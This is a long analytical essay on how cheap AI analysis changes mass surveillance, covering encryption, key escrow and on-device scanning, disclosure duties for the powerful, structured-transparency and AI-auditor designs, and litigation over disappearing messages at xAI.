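Mass surveillance used to need a huge staff. *Privacy, Power, and the Self* (2026) gives a figure of roughly 90,000 full-time officers for the Stasi, the East German secret police. In a country of about 16 million people, that was around one officer for every 180. Even so, the Stasi could not have read and understood everything people wrote to each other.

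Suppose a city has a million residents who each send 40 short messages a day, or 40 million in total. A human reader needs five seconds for each message and costs $25 an hour. A model uses 50 tokens (pieces of text, often short words) per message, including its instructions and a one-word verdict. Suppose it costs $1 per million tokens.

| | Human readers | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Work per day | 55,600 hours | 2 billion tokens |
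| Full-time readers needed | About 6,900 | None |
| Cost per day | $1.4 million | $2,000 |
| Cost per year | $507 million | $730,000 |

The model is about 700 times cheaper, and would still be about 70 times cheaper at ten times the price. At $1 per million tokens, the city could read everything its residents write for 73 cents per person per year.

This leaves out the model's mistakes. Suppose 100 of the day's messages concern a serious crime, and the model finds 90 of them but wrongly flags one in every thousand of the rest. The police would get 90 correct flags and about 40,000 false ones, so only one flag in 445 would be correct. Spending a minute on each flag would take about 84 full-time staff and cost the city nearly $17,000 a day, more than eight times the cost of the model.

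AI surveillance costs the least for governments that care least about accuracy. A police force that needs evidence for a trial has to pay for checks on the results, but a government that wants a list of likely critics could skip them and accept that the list includes thousands of people by mistake.

End-to-end encryption raises the cost again, because the agency has to break into phones or get the messages from the people who wrote them. If breaking into a phone costs $1,000 on average, reading the messages of 100 suspects costs $100,000 and reading those of the whole city costs $1 billion. The agency could still afford targeted surveillance but not mass surveillance. This is probably the strongest argument for encryption as a check on power, because it does not depend on trusting the agency.

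Encryption would not hide metadata, purchases or movements past a street camera, which models can also analyse. *Opacity as Constitutional Capacity*, a conference paper, uses "legibility" for what a state can reliably observe and act on, and "opacity" for how much it cannot see in practice. Opacity can fall a long way without any change in the law if analysis becomes cheap enough.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department

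In 2026, Anthropic and the US Defense Department disagreed over whether an AI company could stop a government from using its models for this kind of surveillance. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was one of four American AI companies that signed contracts with the Department in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million. The Department later wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic objected to two applications, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

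Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* quotes Anthropic's statement that "mass domestic surveillance of Americans constitutes a violation of fundamental rights." Anthropic also argued that current models were not reliable enough for use in weapons. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was having the company designated a "supply-chain risk". The formal decision, on 3 March, barred Anthropic's products from the supply chain for his department's contracts.

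The Department's argument in court was about reliability. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the Department feared people could die if the model refused to cooperate during a military operation. The government cited researchers at one agency whose questions Claude would not answer, and a statement by Anthropic that a possible operation would break its terms of use.

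Hegseth had relied on two separate laws, and the courts disagreed about the results:

- In August, a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic on the designation under a defence procurement law. The judge found it "illegal and baseless" and an act of unlawful retaliation, as Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, reported.
- On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the government on the designation under a 2018 law on supply-chain security. It held that this law does not require the supplier to have hostile motives, and that the Department's worry was reasonable. The dissenting judge thought that the law did require such motives.

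The appeals court considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. It did not find that Anthropic had interfered with anything. The government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate its government model after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

*Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reported on 15 October that Anthropic had asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling exposed American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Five days later, 17 former national security officials who had served under both parties supported the request. They called the designation politically motivated and argued that Hegseth had announced his conclusion before doing the review the law requires. In mid-November the challenge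 was still open, and the government could keep Anthropic's products out of the Department's systems.

None of this shows that the Department planned mass surveillance. It asked for every lawful use, and the disagreement was partly about who should decide. One can reasonably argue that elected officials and courts should set the limits on a government's lawful conduct, without a few AI executives having a veto. But the law may allow a great deal of surveillance. Richards noted in 2013 that the US government could get round many limits on collecting data by buying it from private companies. If that is still possible, the government could legally use a model to analyse purchased records on millions of people.

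The case suggests that a company's refusal is a fairly weak protection. By May the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies in its classified systems. One supplier can decline a use, but the customer can go elsewhere and can also penalise the supplier for refusing. Encryption does not have this weakness, because an agency that cannot read messages cannot analyse them with any company's model.

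### Key escrow and scanning on the device

Governments object to that. For decades, officials have wanted exceptional access, a built-in way for authorities to read encrypted messages. American telephone networks already have something similar, because a 1994 law requires phone companies to build their systems so that the government can intercept calls.

Police have a serious argument for interception, which sometimes uncovers terrible crimes. In a case that Richards cites, surveillance of a terrorism suspect produced evidence that he had murdered his daughter. With end-to-end encryption, investigators depend on the people in the conversation to reveal what was said. This works badly when an adult is grooming a child, because the adult will not cooperate and the child may be too frightened to tell anyone or may not understand what is happening.

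In February 2024 Nevada's attorney general asked a court to stop Meta from offering end-to-end encryption to minors on Messenger. The court rejected the emergency request, though the case continued. At the time Whittaker also criticised British, European and Australian measures on online safety and child abuse material. She thought they would expand content monitoring in the name of accountability.

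There are two main ways to provide exceptional access. With key escrow, an authority holds a spare key:

1. The sender's phone makes up a new key and encrypts the message with it.
2. The phone locks one copy of that key so that only the recipient can open it, and another so that only the authority can.
3. An investigator with a warrant obtains the encrypted message, and the authority unlocks its copy of the key.

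Under key escrow, the authority's key has to work for every phone and stay available for years. Anyone who steals it can read every message they have collected. Well-designed messaging apps delete the key to each message after use, so that someone who seizes a phone later cannot decrypt old traffic. Escrow removes this protection by keeping another way to decrypt the messages. Splitting the authority's key between two agencies would make theft harder, but the agencies would have to combine the parts for every warrant, so the system would be in constant use.

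The US government proposed a version of this in the 1990s with the Clipper chip, an encryption chip whose keys the government would hold. The researcher Matt Blaze found a serious flaw within months after its specification was published. The government eventually gave up and lifted nearly all its controls on strong encryption in 1999. But Whittaker points to documents Edward Snowden leaked about a secret programme that began the following year. Under it, the National Security Agency allegedly paid the security company RSA $10 million to put a weakness into software that RSA sold.

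The other method is to scan messages on the phone before it encrypts them. To find known images of child abuse, the phone computes a digital fingerprint of each picture, compares it with a list, and reports any match. To find new images or grooming, the phone would need an AI model that classifies pictures and messages. Supporters of scanning can truthfully say that the encryption still works and that nobody reads innocent messages.

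Users cannot check what their phones are scanning for. Nobody can publish the abuse images behind the list of fingerprints, so users could not tell if one of the fingerprints came from a banned leaflet. A government could start with child abuse images and add other material later without changing the software on any phone.

Errors would also be a problem at this scale. If people send a billion pictures a day, fingerprint matching that is wrong once in a million times would produce 1,000 false reports daily, and an AI model that is wrong once in a thousand times would produce a million. Each false report could send someone's private family photographs to a stranger. Meanwhile, an offender who knows about the scanning can alter the images or use a different app.

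Buterin's objections to exceptional access mostly concern the people and organisations that would run it. In practice, many companies of uneven quality hold the data. Employees with access can sell it, as when Twitter staff passed information about dissidents to Saudi Arabia, and hackers can steal it. A government that people trust today may also be replaced by one they should fear, which would inherit both the access and the stored data.

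Whittaker adds that a weakness in one country affects people everywhere. Belarus's government-in-exile relies on the same apps as people in London, so a British law that weakened those apps would make that government's members less safe. Even if a company offered the weaker version only in Britain, anyone writing to a British user would be exposed too.

These objections are stronger against access to everyone's messages than against police hacking in general. Breaking into a suspect's phone under a warrant takes money and effort for each suspect, which limits how often investigators can do it. It also leaves alone the messages of people unconnected to the case.

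### Whether exceptional access would reach the powerful

There are several reasons to expect exceptional access to work badly as a safeguard against coups, even though it could expose a secret deal between an AI executive and an official.

A police force or intelligence agency would hold the key to private messages, and its chiefs usually answer to the government of the day. Investigators would have to ask permission to read their own minister's messages. A head of state planning to seize power would have the most to gain, since he could use the key to find the judges, officers and journalists who might resist. Governments might also exempt their own communications on grounds of national security.

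Powerful people could also switch tools. Encryption software is freely available around the world, and the head of an AI company employs engineers who could set up a private messaging service in a day. Ordinary users mostly stay with the app their friends use.

Key escrow would not recover disappearing messages. An escrowed key is useful only if somebody has kept the encrypted text, and a carrier that only forwards messages keeps no copies. Investigators would have to start intercepting messages before a deal took place, when they might have no reason to suspect anyone, or the law would have to make carriers store everybody's encrypted messages in case some became relevant later.

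Some of this depends on how a country designs the system. If a court and an independent prosecutor each held half of the key, a minister alone could not block an inquiry. Powerful people are also often careless, and some would keep using a popular app even if they knew a court could open it. So exceptional access would probably catch a few officials and executives, but it would expose the whole population and would fail most often against the best-prepared plotters.

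### AI assistants inside encrypted apps

AI assistants could weaken private messaging even without a law on exceptional access. An assistant that summarises a group chat or drafts a reply needs to read the messages. It gets them on the phone after they are decrypted, so encryption does not prevent it from reading them.

Who can read the messages an AI model processes depends partly on where the model runs. If it runs on the phone, the messages can stay there. If the phone sends them to a company's servers, the company may be able to read them, keep them and hand them over to a court, unless it uses a protection such as trusted hardware. Vitalik Buterin expected to see AI products that passively collect people's browsing, email and chat history. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin calls for stronger privacy protections* quotes him as writing, "In theory, your data stays private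 to you." He added that this did not always seem to be true in practice.

One person's choice to use an AI assistant can affect everybody in the conversation. Suppose ten people share a chat, and each has an independent 20% chance of using an assistant that sends messages to a server. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The others may never find out. A disappearing message could also remain in the assistant's records after every phone has deleted it.

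An assistant's logs could expose a careless executive as easily as a dissident, and an investigator might one day find missing evidence of a secret deal in them. But the executive can order her staff to switch assistants off, and she can pay for a model that runs on her own machines. A source writing to a journalist has to rely on the journalist to have the right phone settings.

Assistants also make scanning easier to introduce. Scanning is expensive and controversial largely because it requires putting software on people's phones that reads and evaluates their messages. Once millions of people have installed an assistant for their own convenience, a government would only have to order the company that makes it to add a reporting rule.

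Buterin prefers to process sensitive data on the user's own device wherever possible. Where the device is not powerful enough, he would use fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on data without decrypting it. He also wants open hardware that outsiders can inspect. Running the model on the phone keeps the company from receiving the messages, but a later update could still add a reporting rule. Users would need some way to check what the assistant does with what it reads.

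## The case for privacy for citizens and disclosure by the powerful

Some writers argue that laws and technology should give the powerful less privacy than everyone else, because they think secrecy does the most harm when the powerful have it and the most good when other people do.

In *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2008) argued that forcing governments to be open is generally good, because it narrows the gap in power between them and ordinary people, while forcing ordinary people to be open is generally bad, because it widens that gap. He gave the example of a police officer who demands to see someone's identity card. The officer can then search databases for that person, open a file on them or add them to a watch list. Seeing the officer's card in return gives the person no comparable power.

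One approach is to tie disclosure to office, so that people who hold public or corporate power must keep records and others need not. The science-fiction author David Brin would instead let citizens watch whoever is watching them. A newer idea, structured transparency, would let an overseer learn the answer to an agreed question and nothing else.

### Records as a condition of office

Under an office-based rule, the duty to keep a message depends on the sender's job and the message's subject. An official who negotiates with an AI company has to save his messages about the negotiations, whichever phone he uses, but he can let messages to his family disappear.

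The best-known American example is the Presidential Records Act of 1978. Presidents previously owned the papers from their time in office, and Martin Van Buren burned some of his, according to Salon's *DOJ Presidential Records Act argument threatens to send us back* (2026). Congress changed the rule after Richard Nixon tried to keep incriminating material from the public. Law & Crime's *DOJ waits 26 pages to reveal Mar-a-Lago rationale behind memo* quotes the law as giving the United States "complete ownership, possession, and control" of the records. The president must adequately document his decisions and deliberations and may not destroy records without the archivist's agreement. The public gets access only later, which leaves some room for frank discussion.

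Such a rule is compatible with end-to-end encryption. An official can use Signal as long as a copy of each official message goes to the archive. This doesn't require anyone to build a way into other people's phones. Lawmakers could put a similar duty on companies, for example by requiring the chief executive of a frontier developer to keep her messages about who gets access to its models.

### Leaks and the "secrecy tax"

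Insiders sometimes reveal records without waiting for an archive or a court to release them. Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, thought that leaks could both inform the public and make people who plan in secret afraid to communicate.

Assange (2006), in *State and Terrorist Conspiracies*, pictured a conspiracy as nails in a board, with twine running between those who talk to each other. Each link has a weight, *w*, proportional to the amount of important communication that passes along it. The "total conspiratorial power" is the sum of the weights over every pair of members:

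*P* = Σ *w*ᵢⱼ

Ten people who all write to one another have 45 links. If each link has a weight of 1, *P* is 45. If a leak frightens them into writing only to their neighbors in a chain, nine links remain and *P* falls to 9. A warning from one end has to pass through eight people to reach the other.

History of Information's *Wikileaks Manifesto* reproduces a note that Assange published on 31 December 2006, shortly after WikiLeaks began. He argued that the more secretive or unjust an organisation is, the more its leaders fear leaks. They then cut back on efficient communication, and this "secrecy tax" makes the organisation slower to adapt and easier to replace.

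If he was right, encryption and disappearing messages help plotters by lowering the tax. The plotters in the earlier example went ahead only if they thought interception was unlikely, so well-publicised leaks from other people's chats might deter them.

But the tax also falls on honest organisations, and Assange did not measure how much more heavily it falls on unjust ones. A post on the blog Duck of Minerva objected that discretion has value in good government, so wanting it does not prove that someone has something to hide. Leaders who fear leaks can also stop writing things down, which leaves no records to disclose, or confide in fewer people, which concentrates power further.

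Assange's measure also gives an odd result for AI. Someone who carries out a plot with AI systems instead of accomplices has a *P* of zero. Fear of betrayal by associates would not slow that person down, unless the systems kept logs that others could leak.

### Brin's two cities

Brin (1998), in *The Transparent Society*, proposed "reciprocal transparency". The rule formally applies to everyone, but he wants it mainly for its effect on the powerful. The book's opening chapter, *The Challenge of an Open Society*, describes two cities with cameras on every lamp post. In one, only the police see the pictures. In the other, any citizen can view any camera, including those in police headquarters and the camera control room. Homes stay private in the second city, and some other indoor places ban cameras.

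Brin expected cameras and databases to spread whatever the law says, because they keep getting smaller and cheaper. He thought that the rich, the police and skilled specialists would always have them, so a ban would take them away only from the public. The only choice left, in his view, was whether ordinary citizens could use them too. He put accountability before privacy because he believed that free people can demand some privacy, but people who cannot see what their rulers do will lose both their freedom and their privacy.

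He compared this to a restaurant. Diners rarely stare at one another, partly because others would catch them. If the owner put paper screens between the tables, a nosy customer could poke a small hole and watch unseen.

In *Can We Save Freedom by Hiding?*, Brin (2015) applied the argument to tools that hide or disguise people's online activity. He thought that elites would use any such tool more effectively than ordinary people, and that software would identify pseudonymous writers from their language. He also said that phone cameras had forced American police to treat minorities more carefully.

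Schneier's main objection was that mutual disclosure fails when the two sides start with unequal power. He suggested thinking of existing power as an exponent that determines how much each side gains from new information. If a citizen's exponent is 1 and an agency's is 2, and each learns ten units about the other, the citizen gains 10 and the agency gains 100, so an equal exchange widens the gap between them.

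Brin, in *In Defense of a Transparent Society*, replied that powerful people also gain more from secrets, so secrecy doesn't solve the problem either. He argued that citizens can increase their own power by joining campaign groups, and that governments can set rival elites to watch each other. He also noted that Schneier had ended by praising a case of a citizen watching the police. Erik Crespo, aged 17, was arrested over a shooting and secretly recorded his interrogation on an MP3 player. A detective later denied under oath that he had questioned Crespo. After the defence produced the recording, prosecutors offered Crespo seven years in prison instead of 15, and the detective faced perjury charges.

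The Crespo case shows that citizens can sometimes watch the powerful effectively. It worked because he was in the room and a court was willing to listen. A citizen can film an officer in the street, but she can't film an AI company's training run or a minister's group chat. Access to the same footage as an agency would not be enough either, since the agency can use thousands of AI systems to analyse every camera in the city while she watches one. The restaurant seems a poor comparison, because a person being watched through a database search can't catch anyone staring.

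The evidence so far for Brin's prediction that hiding will fail is mixed. Signal had little data to give a grand jury, but the FBI recovered deleted messages from a phone, which fits his expectation that the weak point would be the room or device where someone reads or types a message.

### Answers without the data

Structured transparency is based on the hope that overseers can often do their job without seeing everything. In *The Future of Surveillance*, a 2018 talk, the researcher Ben Garfinkel gave the example of a bag that may contain a bomb. An officer without tools can open it and see everything inside, or leave it shut and learn nothing. An officer with a sniffer dog opens the bag only if the dog barks. The owner can also see that the officer used a dog and hear whether it barked.

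How much privacy a sniffer dog protects depends on its accuracy. If 10,000 people carry bags through a checkpoint and the dog wrongly barks at one in every hundred innocent bags, the officer opens about 100 innocent bags and leaves about 9,900 shut.

Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, a paper that Garfinkel co-wrote, describe three reasons why this is usually difficult:

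- Copying. Someone who receives information can generally use it for anything.
- Bundling. A driver's licence shows a name and address to a doorman who needs only an age, and he would not trust a date of birth cut out of the card.
- Recursive oversight. An overseer who sees all the data becomes another powerful party that somebody has to watch.

They break a solution into five parts and illustrate them using the example of a letter. The last column of the table applies the parts to an AI company. In this example, an inspector wants to know whether a government agency used a model before it was released, but the company logs that contain the answer also contain other customers' requests.

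| Part | In a letter | In the inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | An envelope stops the postal service from reading it | A program searches the logs, and the inspector never sees them |
| Output privacy | The writer leaves out sensitive details | The answer is yes or no, without a clue to what the agency asked |
| Input verification | A signature shows who wrote it | The logs carry proof that they came from the company's servers |
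| Output verification | A wax seal shows that nobody has tampered with it | The inspector can confirm that the program ran the agreed search |
| Flow governance | The letter travels in a safe that only the recipient can open | Neither the company nor the inspector can change the question alone |

Cryptography can provide some of these parts. Secure multiparty computation lets several parties calculate a joint answer without showing each other their data. Suppose companies A, B and C have had 3, 5 and 9 serious incidents, and want to publish only the total. Each company splits its number into three random pieces that add up to it, keeps one and sends one to each of the other two companies.

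| | Piece held by A | Piece held by B | Piece held by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's 3 incidents | 40 | −25 | −12 |
| B's 5 incidents | −7 | 30 | −18 |
| C's 9 incidents | 16 | −2 | −5 |
| Sum | 49 | 3 | −35 |

Each company publishes the sum of the pieces it holds, and the three sums add up to 17. A single piece reveals nothing useful about the number behind it (real systems draw the pieces from a far larger range). But if A and B share their counts, they can subtract their combined 8 incidents from 17 and learn that C had 9. Better encryption would not prevent this failure of output privacy.

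Garfinkel described how police could use such methods to find someone who had robbed three banks. Police traditionally collect the records of phone towers near each bank, which can cover tens of thousands of people, and look for a number that appears in all three sets. A 2014 paper showed how to extract only the matching entries, which might belong to one or two people. Garfinkel believed that Estonia's government had used a related method to find tax fraud without collecting companies' private accounts.

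*Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) extends the framework to AI, on the grounds that it could let small organisations audit information they cannot see. This would help with Brin's problem of unequal power, because a small auditor could check a large company without matching its resources. Trask and colleagues acknowledged that the methods were slow and lacked the general-purpose software needed for wide use.

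They also warned that we must always ask whom an information flow is ideal for. Scanning messages on people's phones is like using a sniffer dog, since both are meant to report only prohibited material. But users cannot check or control what the scanning looks for, so it offers some input privacy without the verification and shared control that would make it trustworthy.

### AI as the inspector

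Checking whether an institution told the truth is harder to specify than a search for a known phone number. It usually takes judgement, so somebody has had to read the documents. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, a 2026 essay from the organisation behind the report on AI-enabled coups, proposes that AI could do much of this reading.

In its design for democratic oversight:

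1. A public institution regularly deposits its operational records in a secure system run by or for an oversight body. No person has routine access to them.
2. AI systems compare the records with the institution's press releases, budgets and other public statements.
3. They investigate mismatches, as well as decisions that broke normal procedures.
4. They alert a person if a problem is large enough and they are confident enough about it. The alert gives the finding but not the underlying records.

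Forethought suggests such checks might prevent scandals like the British Post Office's, in which a faulty computer system led to hundreds of wrongful prosecutions. A simpler version would give existing inspectors better tools for data they can already see. Forethought thinks current AI can do the basic work, but that institutions might tamper with their deposits and that false alarms could damage people's reputations.

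This system would not receive a disappearing chat between an executive and an official, so it would still need a rule requiring them to keep records. But it could detect that an inquiry into the company had lapsed without the usual steps. That would give an investigator a reason to question both of them while they still remembered the conversation.

Forethought's other design, confidential monitoring, is for parties that agree to be checked. When organisation A wants to prove something to organisation B without showing B its files, the two jointly hire an AI auditor and agree on the questions. The auditor reads A's data, requests anything that seems missing, and reports to both sides its conclusions and how confident it is that A did not mislead it. It then deletes the data. Forethought considers this design harder to build, because the most useful versions need very high reliability and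 B may need proof that the hardware is running the agreed program.

### Tools that plotters could use

Forethought warns that confidential coordination tools could also help with price-fixing, crime rings and coup plots. It also sketches a service that introduces people with compatible aims. Such a service could let an officer register privately that he would support a coup and tell him about other supporters only when enough had registered. He would not have to risk asking the wrong person. If outsiders could see the registrations, the plot would be difficult to organise, but governments and companies could use the same information to watch everyone else. Forethought says it does not know how best to resolve this.

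It favours developing some of the tools anyway. It argues that their benefits could be very large, including helping the public coordinate against a small group, and that someone will build them in any case, with less attention to the risks. It also describes some uses as fairly safe, such as open facilitation of group decisions.

The claim that someone will build these tools anyway is a reason to influence their design, but not enough reason on its own to speed them up. A better reason to speed them up is that small groups need the help least, as the price-fixing experiments suggested. Forethought also expects companies to pay for negotiation tools before anyone pays for public oversight, so charities and governments could do the most good by funding oversight tools. It accepts that it is still unclear whether the benefits outweigh the harms.

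AI developers who want to slow down together need some of the same tools. Each may prefer that they all slow down, but may lose business if it slows down alone. Like the plotters in the earlier example, each will agree only if it is confident enough that the others will keep to the plan. They have to talk to reach an agreement, and then check each other to stay confident that it is being kept.

From outside, such talks could look like a cartel, since firms that agree to delay products are also restricting supply. To help distinguish the two, the firms could publish the terms and keep only the evidence of compliance confidential. Regulators could then judge whether the agreement served the public, and each company could protect its trade secrets.

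### Who counts as powerful, and who can make them comply

In his reply to Schneier, Brin asked, "who defines which other person is a dangerous elite?" He expected elites to control the definition and exploit the exceptions. His question applies to any rule aimed at the powerful.

A disclosure law can list the offices it covers, such as ministers and the heads of companies that train frontier models, but this leaves out major investors and a president's informal advisers. If lawmakers extend it to anyone with political influence, it would also cover campaigners and editors, whose sources need secrecy. It may work better to attach the duty to certain decisions. For example, anyone who helps decide which agency gets early access to a model would have to keep their messages about that decision. Lawmakers could still exempt themselves when they write the rule.

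Disclosure rules are harder to enforce against the government itself. In April 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Presidential Records Act was unconstitutional and that the president "need not further comply with its dictates", as The Spokesman-Review's *Justice Dept. says the Presidential Records Act is unconstitutional* reported. The White House promised to maintain its own rigorous records programme. But according to IBTimes UK's *Is the Presidential Records Act Unconstitutional?*, its lawyers introduced looser policies within days, and watchdogs said these weakened protections, particularly for text messages.

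An association of historians and a watchdog group sued, saying that no administration had questioned the presidential records law's constitutionality in the 45 years since it took effect, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit challenges Justice Department memo that declared presidential records law unconstitutional*. In May a federal judge, John Bates, found the law likely constitutional and ordered most White House offices to obey it. Staff who use unofficial messaging accounts must promptly forward copies to government systems. The order does not cover the president or vice-president, because courts generally cannot restrain a president's official conduct, but aides must keep what the president sends them. By August the Justice Department was appealing, Kaplan (2026) reported in *Historians Warn DOJ Move Would Let Donald Trump 'Destroy' Presidential Records*.

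The court restrained officials whose own lawyers had told them the law was void. But the order might not cover a text that a president sent directly to an AI executive, and no later ruling can restore a message that an app has deleted. Bates also suggested that the absence of another scandal on the scale of Watergate showed the law was working. This is weak evidence, because there would also appear to be no scandal if presidents had destroyed the evidence of one.

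Courts can usually compel a company more easily than they can compel a president, because the government can fine the company or prosecute its managers. These penalties help less if the company's secret deal is with the government itself.

Cryptography cannot make up for the lack of enforcement. Neha Narula, who works on some of these technologies, points out that a zero-knowledge proof can show that someone carried out a calculation correctly, but not that the data was accurate or complete. An AI company could delete one day's entries from its logs, run the agreed search on the rest, and prove that it had run the search correctly. To detect the deletion, an overseer would need independent copies of the logs or someone inside the company who knew about it.

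Narula also worries that once proofs become easy, institutions will demand more of them from ordinary people. A ride-hailing app might demand proof that a customer is creditworthy, and a building might require proof of health for entry. Each proof would reveal very little, so people might stop objecting, and would then need permission for more and more of daily life. This would reverse the idea of disclosure by the powerful, since citizens would constantly have to prove things to institutions that prove nothing in return. Narula doubts that markets will prevent this, because most users prefer convenience and platforms profit from data. She wants the law to protect the use of privacy tools and to stop requiring companies to collect specific personal data for the state.

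### Three questions of fact

People who share the aim of keeping power in check can still disagree about private communication, because they expect different answers to three factual questions:

1. Has secret messaging defeated oversight? If courts and archives often lose decisive evidence to deleted chats, there is a strong case for strict record-keeping duties and perhaps for limits on the apps themselves. If investigators usually find what they need elsewhere, the case for touching anyone's messages is weaker.
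2. Who gains from anonymity? Defenders of privacy expect it to help dissidents, journalists and insiders most, since powerful people have other ways to hide. Brin expects elites to make better use of any tool for hiding.
3. Can AI providers stop misuse without naming their users? If they can, people could use powerful models without creating a file that a government might later demand. If they can't, somebody has to choose between more misuse and more surveillance.

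## Whether secret messaging has defeated oversight of companies and governments

Several courts have heard cases in which executives or officials used self-deleting messages, or their opponents accused them of doing so. Only one of the disputes below is between AI companies, and it concerns competition, not an abuse of power. But together they give some idea of what investigators lose when messages disappear and what judges can do about it.

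The AI case began with a deal between Apple and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In June 2024 they announced that Apple would build ChatGPT into the iPhone's operating system, and Elon Musk publicly attacked the plan the same day. In August 2025 two of his companies, the social network X and the AI developer xAI, sued both firms in a federal court in Texas, claiming that the deal unfairly shut out rivals such as xAI's chatbot, Grok. Apple and OpenAI denied this and said the deal was never exclusive.

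### The former finance chief's account

In an American lawsuit each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. On 2 February 2026 OpenAI asked the court to act against xAI for destroying evidence. In its brief, OpenAI (2026) relied mainly on a sworn declaration by xAI's former chief financial officer, who worked there from April 2025 until 25 July, a month before the lawsuit. He now works for OpenAI. As the brief quotes and summarises him, he said that:

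- Disappearing messages were the default way to communicate at xAI, and senior leaders discussed business almost exclusively on Signal. An investor who was a close friend of Musk told him to do the same as soon as he was hired.
- He discussed business with Musk only on Signal and XChat, X's own encrypted messaging service. Musk set the messages to delete within a week. They covered strategy, finances and how Grok compared with competitors' chatbots.
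- The more sensitive the information, the shorter the time executives could see it.
- Staff used email much less than at any other company in his 25-year career.
- He could not recall anyone telling him to preserve documents, although xAI and Musk were already suing OpenAI in another case.

These allegations come from an opponent, through a witness the opponent employs. But he gave his account under oath, and he took part in some of what he describes, such as his chats with Musk. Other parts are his understanding of what people wanted. He said Musk chose short timers "to ensure that communications were not preserved". Musk may have feared lawsuits, but he may also have feared hackers or leaks.

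OpenAI infers that staff put the shortest timers on the messages most likely to matter in court, but the witness it quotes mentioned only sensitive information. A plan for an unreleased model, for example, is sensitive for ordinary commercial reasons.

In November 2025 OpenAI asked xAI to admit that its executives and staff, including Musk, had used disappearing messages for matters relevant to the case since June 2024. xAI marked its answers confidential, so they are known mostly through OpenAI. xAI first objected that the question was irrelevant, then on 31 December denied the claim on the basis that it was not currently aware of any such messages. OpenAI complained that nobody could be aware of messages that no longer existed. Under the court's rules, a party can plead ignorance only after a reasonable inquiry, and OpenAI argued that xAI gave no sign of having asked Musk or anyone else.

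OpenAI said that, at the time of the motion, xAI had produced a handful of corporate policies and no internal emails, texts or chats. That alone does not prove that xAI deleted messages, since a company can be slow or uncooperative in handing over documents it still has.

### What the court has ordered

No ruling on the February motion appears to have been reported. The court has ruled on OpenAI's narrower request from April about where xAI had to look for Musk's messages.

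In its *Order* (2026) of 13 May, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas required X and xAI to produce relevant emails from Musk's accounts at Tesla and SpaceX, which he also runs. The magistrate judge, Hal Ray, reasoned that when an executive does company business through another account, the company controls that account for discovery purposes. He also found Musk's text and XChat accounts relevant. The companies said they were still working on the texts and XChats, and he gave them until 3 June to finish. Some of those chats may therefore have survived, or the lawyers may still have been checking.

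Two weeks later OpenAI complained that it had received only 10 emails written by Musk, two of his text exchanges and no Signal or XChat messages, according to MLex's *OpenAI says US judge should reject X's objection to producing Musk messages* (2026). X replied that Musk was not a plaintiff and that nobody was refusing to cooperate. It said that if OpenAI wanted emails from Tesla and SpaceX, it should subpoena them, according to MLex's *X Corp. defends objection to producing Musk messages in US antitrust suit* (2026).

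The trial judge, Mark Pittman, upheld Ray's order in early June. 9to5Mac's *Court orders Elon Musk to turn over Tesla and SpaceX emails* quotes him as finding "reason to believe" Musk did business for X or xAI on the other accounts. The evidence included financial updates that xAI's finance chief had sent to Musk's SpaceX address. This seems to conflict with the former finance chief's statement that he and Musk used only Signal and XChat, but he left in July 2025, so someone else may have sent the updates.

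As the emails illustrate, hidden dealings can come out because people who mostly use disappearing messages still send some things by email, and a copy can turn up in an account they were not thinking about. Ray's reasoning also makes it harder for an executive to escape discovery by moving company business to a private phone. But the order can only yield what still exists. If the witness is right about the timers, his chats with Musk about Grok disappeared within a week, and unless a phone or backup kept a copy, the court can learn what they said only from the two men's memories.

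Apple left the case in September 2026, when X and xAI dropped their claims against it after a confidential settlement. Nobody had disclosed the terms (Constantin, 2026, *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed*). OpenAI wanted to see them because it thought they might undermine the claims against it. Pittman ordered the parties to show him the agreement in private (Law360, *SpaceXAI, Apple Must Show Texas Judge Antitrust Deal Terms*). xAI had by then become part of SpaceX. He then decided that the agreement was not relevant to the remaining claims and that OpenAI could not have it (Law360, *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*).

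The public knows as little about that settlement as it would about a deleted chat, but a judge has read it, and a later court could order someone to produce it. Confidential records, unlike missing ones, can still be examined in this way, so a duty to keep records need not mean publishing them.

OpenAI is now the only defendant. It has asked Pittman to decide the case in its favour without a trial, and X opposes the request. Unless he does so, a jury will hear the case from 15 March 2027. Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) reports that Pittman told both sides to expect a trial of no more than three or four days.

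### Other courts and Musk's messages

OpenAI's brief cites two earlier cases in which judges found problems with messages from Musk or people close to him. In one, Twitter's (now X's) 2022 lawsuit against Musk in Delaware, the court concluded that people whose files it had ordered searched had probably let Signal delete relevant messages, and that those messages were "irretrievably lost". This finding carries more weight than the accusation against xAI because a judge made it, but the judge found only that the deletion was probable, and nobody can say what was in the messages.

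The second case was Musk's own lawsuit in California over OpenAI's move towards a for-profit structure. In September 2025 the court said Musk's lawyers had "not been transparent" about how they produced documents. It thought something had probably gone badly wrong with his text messages. The court had earlier held that his Tesla and SpaceX emails were within his control, a ruling that Ray later relied on in Texas.

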